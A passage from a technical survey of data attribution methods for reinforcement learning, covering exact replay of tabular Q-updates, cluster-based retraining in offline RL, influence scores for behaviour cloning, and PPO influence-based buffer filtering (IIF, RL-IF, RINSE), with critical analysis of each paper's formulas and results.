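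The bibliography of *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) lists a 2025 version of PIToD in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. A limited search found no independent replication of PIToD and no later masking method for deep critics. *D'BEAST* instead uses exact removal of experiences, on a driving agent that stores its Q-values in a table. It logs every update during training, then replays the log from the same initial table without the chosen updates. The replay computes each target from the replayed table, so a removal also affects other states' values.

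Two replays test the effect of "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to yield. The first skips the updates on these experiences. The second keeps the updates but removes their penalties, which separates the effect of a recorded event from the effect of its reward. In the hardest task in the CARLA driving simulator, the trained agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and neither edited agent reached it from any of them. On a loop without obstacles, the trained agent succeeded from all 40, the agent that skipped bad experiences from 27, and the agent without the penalties from 9. Risky actions may still earn reward for progress, so keeping their updates without the penalties can make these actions look attractive.

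Irfan and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of bad experiences behind single decisions. For 46 of 47 decisions, removing or neutralizing a small group made the agent choose the same action as an edited agent that later failed. The median group contained one experience. In one case, the agent preferred braking and steering left over driving straight by 6.14 points. Skipping a single earlier departure from the road changed this to $-1.49$, so the agent preferred driving straight. Removing only the penalty for that departure reduced the original preference to 0.48 but did not reverse it.

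In 15 of the 46 cases, the group of experiences came from the state that the rejected action led to. In a tabular critic, those experiences can affect the choice only through a bootstrapped target, so frozen-target attribution would have missed them. The search covered only the state of the decision and the states one step later, so it would have missed any more distant sources.

The drop from 33 successes to none is harder to interpret. Bad experiences make up 22 percent of the edited updates in that task, and Irfan and colleagues did not test removing an equal number of ordinary updates. They trained each stage only once, and many choices in the hardest task were close to ties. Replay also keeps the later driving data fixed, as PIToD does.

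They propose using exact replay as a reference for approximate methods. To test PIToD this way, one could train a tabular ensemble with masks, log its updates, and compare the flipped-mask scores with the results of exact replay, especially where an experience affects a value estimate only through another state's target.

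## Retraining without groups of trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

Irfan and colleagues could compute the exact effect of removing experiences because replaying a log of table updates takes little time. Retraining a deep critic is practical only if there are few deletions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new experience, so deleting some records doesn't change the others. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) sort the recorded trajectories into about ten clusters and, for each cluster, train a new agent on the data without it. Their aim is to explain an agent's choice of action, but they also report each agent's estimated value at the start of an episode, so their results include a removal experiment on deep critics with bootstrapped targets.

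### From trajectories to a decision

The method starts with a sequence encoder, a network that reads a trajectory's observations, actions and rewards in order and produces a vector for each one. The average of these vectors is the trajectory's embedding. The encoder was a recurrent network for a small grid world and a pretrained transformer for the other two tasks, the Atari game Seaquest and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Deshmukh and colleagues first cut the longer trajectories into pieces of 30 steps in Seaquest and 25 in HalfCheetah, so in those tasks the method removes pieces of episodes.

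X-means, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, then groups the embeddings. Many clusters correspond to recognisable behaviour, such as falling into lava, refilling the submarine's oxygen or running with long strides. For each cluster $c$, the program trains a policy $\pi_{-c}$ on all the other data, with the same algorithm, initial weights and settings as the original policy $\pi$.

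Each dataset also gets a single embedding. The program adds up the trajectory embeddings $t_j$, divides by a constant $M$ and applies a softmax with temperature $T$, which turns the result into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\bar d = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{MT}\sum_j t_j\Big).$$

Let $\bar d_{-c}$ be the embedding of the dataset without cluster $c$. To explain the action $\pi(s)$, the method finds the retrained policies whose actions differ most from it, then picks the one whose dataset embedding changed least:

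$$K(s) = \arg\max_c\; d\big(\pi(s), \pi_{-c}(s)\big), \qquad c^*(s) = \arg\min_{c\,\in K(s)} W(\bar d, \bar d_{-c}).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between actions and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The program selects the three trajectories in the chosen cluster that best match the situation.

The second step is meant to find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the decision, but $W$ does not measure the size of the set. A softmax ignores a constant added to every entry, so removing any number of trajectories whose embeddings each have equal entries would leave the distance at zero. The step also matters only when several policies tie for the largest change in action. Ties can be common with discrete actions but should almost never happen with HalfCheetah's continuous joint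 torques.

The published rule always selects a cluster, even when no removal changed the action. In the grid world, the shares of states where each of the ten retrained policies chose a different action add up to 82 percent, so no single cluster was necessary for the decision in at least 18 percent of states. In those states, all ten policies tie at a distance of zero, and the rule selects the cluster whose removal changed the dataset embedding least.

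### Changes in value and changes in action

Deshmukh and colleagues compare the policies with three measures. One is the initial-state value $\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$, the expected return that an agent's learned values predict from the start of an episode. The influence of removing a cluster on this estimate is the difference between the retrained agent's initial-state value and the original agent's. An offline critic can overrate actions missing from the data, and no new experience corrects it, so a high estimate does not prove that a policy is good.

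The second measure is the local mean absolute action-value difference,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,\pi_{-c}(s))\,\big|,$$

where both terms use the original agent's critic. It shows how differently that critic rates the two policies' actions, and the retrained critic plays no part in it. The third, action contrast, is the share of states where the two policies choose different actions. For continuous actions it is the mean squared difference between them.

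| | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | 60 | 717 | 1,000 |
| Clusters | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Training algorithm | model-based | discrete SAC | SAC |
| Initial-state value, all data | 0.306 | 86.0 | 131.5 |
| Initial-state value without one cluster | 0.286–0.306 | 3.0–89.2 | 83.6–138.8 |
| Removals that raised the value | 0 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Action-value difference | 0.001–0.071 | 1.55–1.94 | 0.47–0.97 |
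| Action contrast | 2–14% of states | 90–94% of states | 0.48–1.35 |

According to the paper's text, the original agent's initial-state value matches or exceeds that of every retrained agent in all three tasks. In the published figures, however, five of the 18 removals in Seaquest and HalfCheetah raised the value. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that an agent with access to every behaviour should do better than one that lacks some of them, but removing data can raise a value estimate. In the three-state chain, deleting the exit with reward 0 raises the value of $s_1$ from 0.81 to 1.62. One of the two Seaquest clusters whose removal raised the value contains pieces in which the submarine bursts after a collision, and removing these records of failure could well have raised the estimate in the same way.

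The clusters with large effects on value were not the ones to which the method attributed the most decisions. In Seaquest, removing cluster 3 cut the initial-state value from 86 to 3, yet the method attributed 3 percent of decisions to it, fewer than to any other cluster. It attributed 57 percent to the two clusters whose removal slightly raised the value. In HalfCheetah, removing the long forward strides lowered the value by 36 percent, the largest fall in that task, but the method attributed more decisions to another cluster, whose removal raised the value.

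The dataset distance may explain much of the pattern in Seaquest, where the five clusters whose removal changed the dataset embedding least received 88 percent of the attributions. But it cannot be the only factor. If the action distance $d$ were 1 whenever two actions differ, the cluster with the smallest dataset distance would receive the attribution in about 93 percent of states. It received the attribution in 31 percent. The program probably used a finer action distance, which the paper does not specify.

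Deshmukh and colleagues also report that the action-value difference and action contrast are highly correlated, meaning that the original critic rates the most contrasting actions low. The correlation across clusters, calculated from the published figures, is 0.99 in HalfCheetah but only 0.45 in Seaquest, where it depends on a single cluster.

To test generality, they repeated the Seaquest experiment with discrete batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the data. The same two clusters received most of the attributions. Some of this agreement comes from using the same clusters and dataset distances for both algorithms. The effects on value agree much less, with a rank correlation of 0.24. Removing cluster 3 cut the SAC agent's value by 97 percent but the batch-constrained agent's by 19 percent. The published action contrasts for the two algorithms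 are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for separately trained policies and suggests a copying error.

The two algorithms' initial-state values, 86 and 1.39, also differ by a factor of 62. Different reward scales or SAC's bonus for randomness could explain some of this gap. Otherwise, at least one critic's estimate of the return is far off, and the removal effects reflect its errors as well as anything it learned correctly.

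### The human study

Deshmukh and colleagues asked ten people who knew the grid world well to judge explanations of an agent's moves. The choices included trajectories from the attributed cluster, a random trajectory and one from a different cluster. When participants had to pick the best explanation, they chose an attributed trajectory 70 percent of the time on average. When they could mark every relevant trajectory, nine chose one of the attributed trajectories, but they rated the other attributed trajectory about as highly as a random one.

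If the first task offered the same four trajectories as the second, two of them attributed, guessing would have given 50 percent. The paper also treats agreement as evidence for the method and the remaining 30 percent as evidence that people misjudge what drives an agent, so no result could have counted against the attributions. Even perfect agreement would show only that the attributions seem plausible to people who have no access to the agent's training.

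### What the reproducibility studies found

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested four claims from *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*. They had the original code only for the grid world, so they rebuilt the other experiments. They also added the Atari game Q\*bert. They judged that three claims held partially and the fourth lacked support.

The first claim, that training on fewer trajectories lowers the initial-state value, did not hold in HalfCheetah or Q\*bert. The HalfCheetah result agrees with the original figures, in which three of ten removals raised the value, by at most 5 percent.

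Abdel Sadek and colleagues found partial support for the second claim, that the trajectories in a cluster share a high-level pattern, and tested it further with other encoders and clustering algorithms. A recognisable pattern makes an explanation easier to read, but it is little evidence of influence. Two trajectories can look alike and have opposite effects on a value if one ends in a reward and the other just misses it.

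The third claim, that trajectories far from a state can influence the decision there, matters most for bootstrapped targets. In the original evidence, an agent in cell (1,1) of the grid world chose to move right, and the method attributed this choice to one trajectory that passes through the cell and two that do not. However, the program had removed the whole cluster, so the nearby trajectory alone may have been responsible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues introduced a quantitative measure of distant influence and again found partial support. A more direct test would remove only trajectories that never enter the cell and check whether the action changes.

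They could not support the fourth claim, that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories, because the original experiments on it were too limited.

A second group, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), reached a more favourable verdict in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They rebuilt the Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments, tried alternative clusterings and ranked the trajectories within each cluster. They concluded that the method is effective, but people in their expanded study found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. The two groups mostly disagree about how much supporting evidence is enough, and neither compared the attributions with a separate measurement of influence.

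### Effects that retraining captures and effects it mixes together

Retraining captures every way that deleting trajectories can change a value estimate, including changes through bootstrapped targets, which TracIn and frozen-target attribution miss. It needs no coupling matrix or record of the updates, and it works with a target network, a maximum over actions or any optimizer. Importance sampling can also score whole trajectories, without retraining, but it gives no information about a critic.

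Grouping similar trajectories also helps with near-duplicates, because deleting a cluster removes all copies of a route at once. Retraining then takes one run per cluster, so Seaquest needs nine runs in total instead of 718.

Retraining without a cluster gives a single number for the whole cluster, even though its members may have had opposite effects. Suppose the chain's two exits, with rewards 2 and 0, fall into one cluster. Removing the first alone changes $V(s_1)$ by $-0.81$, and removing the second alone changes it by $+0.81$. Removing both and retraining a table from zero changes it by $-0.81$, the same as removing only the first. A reader could conclude that both exits raised the value, although the second exit lowered it. Retraining without random halves of the cluster would begin to separate the two effects, but each half needs another run.

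Removing part of an episode, such as a 30-step piece from the middle, also leaves a gap. A neural critic's value estimate for the last state before the gap then spreads back through the targets of all earlier states, so the measured effect combines the loss of the piece's rewards with whatever the network estimates in their place.

Random variation between training runs, a general problem for removal experiments, may account for much of the change in actions on the Atari games. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two policies that chose uniformly at random would disagree in 94 percent of states. The retrained policies disagreed with the original in 90 to 94 percent of states, whichever cluster was removed. In a further experiment on Breakout, which has four actions, random policies would disagree in 75 percent of states, and the measured range was 67 to 76 percent. In both games, the retrained policies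 therefore matched the original's choices at close to the rate expected by chance.

One explanation is that many actions in these games are nearly equivalent, so small differences in training decide between them. The original Seaquest critic's values for the retrained policies' actions differed by only 1.6 to 1.9 points on average, compared with an initial-state value of 86. Deshmukh and colleagues gave all the agents the same initial weights, but a smaller dataset still changes the random batches and the whole course of training. Measuring how much disagreement a missing cluster adds would require a second agent trained on all the data with different batches. The fall in initial-state value from 86 to 3 is harder to attribute to chance, although chance can't be ruled out with only one run per cluster.

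Retraining also changes the policy and the critic together. Write $\hat V_D^{\pi}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ estimated from dataset $D$. The total change at $s_0$ is

$$\hat V_{D\setminus c}^{\pi_{-c}} - \hat V_D^{\pi} = \underbrace{\hat V_{D\setminus c}^{\pi} - \hat V_D^{\pi}}_{\text{same policy, less data}} + \underbrace{\hat V_{D\setminus c}^{\pi_{-c}} - \hat V_{D\setminus c}^{\pi}}_{\text{same data, new policy}}.$$

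The two parts can offset each other, as in the Q-learning version of the chain, which has a second action $b$ at $s_3$. Deleting the exit with reward 2 changes $V(s_1)$ by $-0.81$ if the policy keeps choosing $a$. Switching to $b$ adds 0.729, so the total change is only $-0.081$. From the total alone, an experimenter would conclude that the exit hardly mattered to the value of $s_1$. Running FQE for the original policy on each reduced dataset would measure the first part, and subtracting it from the total would give the second. This takes one extra evaluation per cluster, but the evaluation needs records of the actions that $\pi$ takes, and the deleted cluster may have held the only ones.

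### Behaviour segments

A long trajectory can contain several behaviours, and fixed 25-step pieces may cut one in half. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore use the data to find where one behaviour ends and the next begins. A transformer takes sequences of states and actions, replaces each internal vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a learned codebook, and predicts the following states from these codes. The method then builds a graph with one node per code and divides it into clusters. Each stretch of a trajectory whose codes belong to one cluster is a behaviour segment.

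The links in the graph should be strong between codes that often follow each other and between codes that are similar. The printed formula for the link from code $i$ to code $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j\rVert^2,$$

where the count is a normalised frequency. With a positive $\lambda$, this gives codes that are further apart a stronger link, the reverse of the stated aim. The distance should enter with a minus sign or through a function that decreases with distance.

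Rishav and colleagues attribute an action by training a separate policy to imitate each behaviour and choosing the behaviour whose policy predicts the most similar action. The method finds similar behaviour in the data, but it does not test whether the agent would have acted differently without that behaviour, because they do not retrain the agent without it. The method also ignores rewards, so at the start of the corridor it would match a step towards the goal with similar recorded steps, even if the agent learned that step from a reward at the other end.

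In the journal version, Rishav and colleagues report that behaviour segments did better than trajectory-level baselines on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence in four offline environments. The segments could also serve as the units for retraining. Removing every segment of one behaviour would be easier to interpret than removing arbitrary pieces, although it would still leave gaps in the episodes.

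### Removal effects with several objectives

Some agents must balance conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) use retraining to find which behaviours shift that balance. They record 25 episodes from a trained agent for each of three weightings of the objectives, with 5 percent of actions random. They cut the episodes into overlapping 20-step pieces and cluster these. They then train one smaller copy of the agent on all the pieces and, for each cluster, another on the data without that cluster.

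Let $R^i$ be the return that the full copy earns on objective $i$ and $R^i_{-c}$ the return of the copy trained without cluster $c$. The relative change and the score for two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are

$$\Delta^i = \frac{R^i - R^i_{-c}}{R^i}, \qquad \mathrm{RAS}(c) = \big|\,w_1\Delta^1 - w_2\Delta^2\,\big|.$$

The score is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and harms the other, and close to zero when the cluster helps both equally. (The printed formula repeats $\Delta^1$ in the second term, evidently by mistake.) In Ant, a four-legged robot with separate rewards for movement along two axes, removing a cluster of fast diagonal movement lowered both returns by 13 to 14 percent, but the cluster scored only 0.004 at equal weights.

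The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, again with equal weights. Removing a cluster of short, slow hops raised the speed return by 34 percent and lowered the energy-saving return by 15 percent. Removing a cluster of longer strides lowered the speed return by 29 percent and raised the energy-saving return by 11 percent. Videos of the clusters fit these changes, although the paper's discussion states the first result backwards. When speed had three quarters of the weight, no removal changed either return by more than 5 percent. The printed scores include the weights for the other two robots but not for HalfCheetah, so they are not comparable across robots.

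The copies do not always behave like the original agent. In Swimmer at one setting, the full copy scored 69.8 on the distance objective, while the original agent scored 51.3. That gap is 26 percent of the copy's return, about as large as the biggest removal effect at that setting (28 percent). Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that copying may shift behaviour, but they do not report the spread between repeated training runs, which would show whether the smaller removal effects are real.

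TREX also measures actual returns, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues used a critic's estimate, so an overoptimistic critic cannot distort the comparison. But its agents are decision transformers, which learn to predict the recorded action from earlier states, actions and returns. They have no bootstrapped critic, and deleting a cluster leaves the labels on the remaining pieces unchanged. The results support using clustering and retraining to study behaviour, but they do not test whether the method can trace a value through bootstrapped targets.

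### Imitation learning and fixed labels

When the labels are fixed, influence functions can replace much of the retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score demonstrations for robots that learn by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The output of interest is the policy's expected return $J$ when it controls the robot. Giving demonstration $\xi$ slightly more weight changes the return at the rate

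$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi,\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the average imitation loss over the demonstration and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss. This is Koh and Liang's formula with the return as the output.

The return depends on the robot's environment, which the program cannot differentiate. Agia and colleagues use a standard identity from policy-gradient methods to express $\nabla_\theta J$ through the probabilities of the actions the robot took:

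$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H_T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a test run of $H_T$ steps, $R(\tau)$ is $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure, and $\psi$ is the influence of one demonstrated step on the log-probability of one action in the test run. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The program estimates the average from a set of test runs and needs only one trained policy.

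In RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, policies could match the best previous results when trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected by these scores. Physical robots showed similar gains. These results test whether the scores select useful data, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the effect of removing each demonstration.

CUPID accounts for sequential decisions only through its test runs. Deleting one demonstration does not change the recorded actions in the others, so the symmetric Hessian $H$ of the imitation loss is the right matrix. A critic's output is easier to handle because $V(s)$ can be differentiated directly, without test runs. But deleting data also changes the critic's training targets, so the same formula would need the asymmetric matrix $A_\theta$ in place of $H$ to avoid frozen-target attribution.

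## Gradient tracing while a policy is being trained

CUPID scores a fixed set of demonstrations. In online training, the agent collects data with its current policy, updates the policy on those data and then collects more, so a record changes the parameters and, through them, the records collected later.

Suppose an agent can open a left door for a reward of 0.5 or a right door for a reward of 1. It tries each door once and stores the reward as that door's value. It then always opens the door with the higher value, so it goes right ten more times. If we delete the update from its first visit to the right door and replay the ten later visits, that door's value is still 1, so the first visit has no influence on it. If we instead let the agent choose again after the deletion, the right door still has its starting value of 0, and the agent goes left every time. The influence is then $-1$ because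 the right door's final value drops from 1 to 0.

### PPO and its critic

Research on this problem has concentrated on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training robots, game players and language models. In each round, the agent fills a buffer with records from its current policy. The program makes several passes over the buffer and then discards it. PPO maximises the average over the buffer of

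$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data and $\hat A$ is the advantage estimate. A positive estimate makes the recorded action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The clipping, set by a small constant $c$, limits how far one round can move the policy.

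The critic enters through $\hat A$. PPO usually computes it by generalized advantage estimation, a discounted sum of TD errors,

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

As in Mann and colleagues' method, $\lambda$ sets the mix of targets, from one-step targets at 0 to full returns at 1. The program computes the advantage estimates once, when it collects the data, and stores them with the records.

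Common implementations train the critic towards the bootstrapped target $V(s_t) + \hat A_t$. The current state's own value cancels out, but the critic's prediction $m$ steps ahead has a weight of $\gamma(1-\lambda)(\gamma\lambda)^{m-1}$. With the typical settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, these weights add up to 0.83 over a long episode. The critic that computed the stored values therefore works like a target network that is updated once per round of training.

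### Scoring records within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the problem of later data by attributing each training round separately. The buffer is fixed during a round, so TracIn applies as it does in supervised learning. The score replaces the training loss with PPO's objective and measures the effect on a function $f$ of the policy's parameters. Because training maximises that objective, a positive score means that the record helped raise $f$.

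The researchers use two choices of $f$. To explain one action, they take its log-probability, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. To explain performance, they cannot easily use the expected return, because it is noisy and the data needed to measure it change with the policy. They use a substitute,

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big],$$

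which rises when the policy favours actions with positive advantage estimates. The reference policy is the one from the start of the round, so the training buffer can also serve as the evaluation data.

The action scores went through three stages during training. In a driving simulator, the researchers traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage estimate or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the influential records came mainly from situations similar to the one being traced. As learning finished, most scores fell close to zero and were dominated by noise. A second environment, Acrobot, showed the same three stages.

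With the return target, the most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, these records included moves away from the goal with positive estimates and moves towards it with negative ones. When the researchers compared the estimates with Monte Carlo averages of the returns, they found that many harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign, and that the errors were large.

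The Monte Carlo check is less independent than it sounds. The main text describes new rollouts from each state and action, but an appendix explains that the averages come from returns already in the buffer. The score also compares each record with the rest of the buffer. At the start of a round $\rho = 1$ and the clipping has no effect, so with $g_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ the score becomes

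$$\big(\hat A_i\, g_i\big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \hat A_j\, g_j\Big).$$

A record therefore counts as harmful when its push on the policy opposes the buffer's average push. If the policy is stored in a table, and a state has two equally likely actions and advantage estimates that sum to zero, a record from that state scores below zero exactly when its estimate has the opposite sign to the average estimate for the same action. Comparing the record's estimate with the buffer's average return for that action will often classify the record the same way. Restarting the simulator from each state would give a cleaner test, and would take little computation in FrozenLake.

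An advantage estimate can also be wrong when the critic is accurate. Suppose the critic correctly values a state at 0.5 and the next one at 0.6. The agent makes the good move between them and then steps into a hole. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the two TD errors are $0.094$ and $-0.6$, so the good move gets an advantage estimate of $0.094 - 0.94 \times 0.6 = -0.47$. The sign is wrong because of the agent's next action. Comparing the stored critic values with fresh average returns would separate errors like this from critic errors.

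The opposite failure can occur when the critic undervalues everything behind one door. Most records of opening that door then get negative estimates, and the few with correct positive estimates score as harmful because they oppose the average. The researchers argue that the average signal is reasonably reliable while PPO is improving. In a round where the driving agent got worse, removing the records with negative scores made it worse still.

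### Filtering the buffer

The researchers turned the scores into a training method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). Each round, IIF computes every record's score at the starting parameters, drops a fraction of the records with negative scores, and trains on the rest. Across six environments, it matched standard PPO's performance in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. Dropping a similar number of records at random made training worse than standard PPO, so the gain did not come from using less data.

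The best fraction of negative records to drop varied from 6.25 percent in BipedalWalker to 50 percent in FrozenLake. The researchers tried several fractions and reported the best one for each environment, which favours IIF. In LunarLander, the average saving fell from 28 percent to 9 percent when they dropped all the negative records instead of an eighth of them. They suspect that the combined influence of several records is not the sum of their individual influences, as happens with linked transitions in off-policy evaluation.

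Simpler filters worked only in FrozenLake, the easiest environment. There, discarding records whose advantage estimate and Monte Carlo average had opposite signs did almost as well as IIF. In MiniGrid, which has many more states, the same rule did no better than standard PPO, probably in part because few states recur often enough to average. Sampling more often from records with large TD errors helped in FrozenLake but slowed learning in LunarLander.

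These results show that the scores can find records to discard, but the researchers caution that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation: a score does not measure how the agent would have turned out without a record. The researchers attribute this partly to TracIn and mainly to the difficulty of following a record's effects through later data collection.

### Carrying a record's effect into later rounds

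*RL-IF* (October 2026) starts from a counterfactual. It removes one occurrence of a record, meaning its use in one minibatch, and lets training continue to the final round, including any changes in the data the agent collects. The influence is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T),$$

where $\tilde\theta_T$ are the final parameters without that occurrence. The target is the negative of $f^{\text{return}}$, with the final policy as the reference, so a negative influence marks an occurrence whose removal would help. The record's uses in other passes over the buffer stay in place.

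To estimate this without retraining, the method unrolls the policy's updates. Let $u_j$ be the disturbance to the policy's parameters after step $j$ of a later round, and $u_0$ the disturbance at the start of that round. Then

$$u_j = (I - \eta H_j)\,u_{j-1} + B_j\,u_0, \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla_\theta\ell(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(x)^\top.$$

Here $\ell$ is the PPO loss, $H_j$ is its average Hessian over a batch of $b$ records, and $P(x)$ is the probability that the policy at the start of the round collects record $x$. The first term, which the paper calls the optimization effect, is the same as in supervised unrolling. The second term is the sampling effect. If the disturbance makes a record more likely to be collected, its gradient gets more weight. This second term is absent in the round of the removal because the agent has already collected that buffer.

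In practice the method replaces $\log P(x)$ with $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This approximation accounts for changes in the actions the agent takes in a state, but not for changes in how often it reaches that state. For example, if an early record causes an agent to turn left at a junction, the approximation reweights the choice at the junction but leaves out the change in how often the agent visits each state in the corridor beyond.

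The researchers tested the full RL-IF and RL-IF-opt, an optimization-only version that drops the sampling term. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they used the linear datamodeling score over two consecutive rounds. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, retrained 32 times without each subset, and let the agent collect new data in the second round. In FrozenLake, they measured the effects of single removals, also over two rounds. The table shows rank correlations for the robots and a Pearson correlation for FrozenLake, with standard errors.

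| Environment | TracIn | RL-IF-opt | Full RL-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
| FrozenLake | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

Following the updates improved the predictions for both robots, although a correlation of about 0.2 still leaves most of the ordering unexplained. The sampling term made no difference for the robots but appears to matter in FrozenLake, where the full version did best and RL-IF-opt did no better than TracIn. The FrozenLake ranking is uncertain because the standard errors are large.

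A theorem in the paper bounds the sampling effect relative to the optimization effect, but it does not cover all the experiments. It assumes plain gradient descent, a learning rate that shrinks from round to round, and $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$, where $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature and $\eta_0$ is the learning rate times the number of steps in the first later round. For Ant, the researchers measured a curvature of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001. Each round makes 20 passes over the buffer, which takes at least 20 steps, so $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least 4.8. The theorem therefore does not apply to Ant, and the case for dropping the sampling term there rests on the measured scores.

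In LunarLander, the researchers found that some records seemed harmful within one round but proved beneficial over several. Single-round scores also overrated records from late in an episode. One plausible reason is that every episode passes through the early states, while the late states depend on the agent's earlier actions. As the policy changes, what the agent learned about those late states may stop being useful.

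An earlier version of the work, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), kept the later buffers fixed, so it measured only the optimization effect, and its estimates correlated strongly with retraining. The October paper includes a similar experiment, in which TracIn agreed well with retraining over one round but failed over longer horizons, while RL-IF's agreement declined slowly over five rounds.

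### RINSE

The filtering method built on these scores, RINSE, trains normally for up to five rounds and stops early if the return falls. It scores every sample with RL-IF-opt, discards some of those with negative influence, goes back to the starting policy and trains again on the remaining data. To reach the same performance as standard PPO, RINSE needed 42.8 percent fewer rollouts on average. (The published figures for the six environments average about 44 percent, and about 32 percent for IIF.)

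Scoring and retraining made each round take 62 to 128 percent longer. RINSE still saved time in four environments but took longer than standard PPO in Ant and FrozenLake. The early stop also helped, since versions that always trained for a fixed number of rounds learned slowly and erratically in Ant and BipedalWalker.

Both groups also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text. *A Snapshot of Influence* reports that IIF took about a quarter of standard PPO's time. In the RL-IF experiments, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF, so IIF's speedup over PPO was probably much smaller there. The set-ups differed, and the original IIF run discarded about half of the data, while the later comparison used a setting of 10 percent.

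### The missing path through the critic

Both methods hold the critic's outputs fixed, so neither traces how a record affects later advantage estimates by changing the critic. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, the target depends only on the policy's parameters, so if the policy and critic are separate networks, a record's effect on the critic adds nothing to the record's score. *RL-IF* follows the policy across rounds, but its recursion has no term for the critic.

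A trace can miss the effect of a faulty reward. Suppose an episode starts in a room where the agent's only action ends the episode, and a broken sensor reports a reward of 1 instead of the correct 0. The critic learns to value the room at 1. An engineer repairs the sensor before the next round. In that round, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$, a step from the hallway into the room has an advantage estimate of $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, so the policy learns to enter the room.

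Without the faulty record, that estimate would have been 0. But the record's only action has probability 1 whatever the policy's parameters are, so its policy gradient is 0 and both methods score it 0. They instead credit the steps into the room, as TracIn credits the unrewarded step in the three-state chain.

The missing effect depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimate for entering the room also includes the negative temporal-difference error that follows, and falls to $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 1 = 0.045$. An error at a single state therefore has little effect on the policy under typical settings. A widespread error can have a larger effect. If the critic overvalues every state on a long route by 1, the advantage of taking that route can rise by up to 0.83 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

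To include this path, the recursion needs a disturbance $v$ for the critic's parameters $\psi$ at the start of each round. While clipping is inactive and $\rho$ is close to 1, it adds

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_i \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\,\big(\nabla_\psi\hat A_i\big)^\top v$$

to the policy's disturbance at each step. The critic's own disturbance follows the recursion for a critic with a target network, with one copy per round and the coupling matrix

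$$C = \frac{1}{b}\sum_i \nabla V(s_i)\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{m\ge1}(\gamma\lambda)^{m-1}\,\nabla V(s_{i+m})\Big]^\top.$$

The multi-round robot experiments may already contain evidence of this path. If retraining the agents also retrained their critics, the measured effects reflect changes in later advantages that the scores leave out. Repeating the retraining with each record's original critic values would show how much of the disagreement between the scores and the measured effects comes from those changes.

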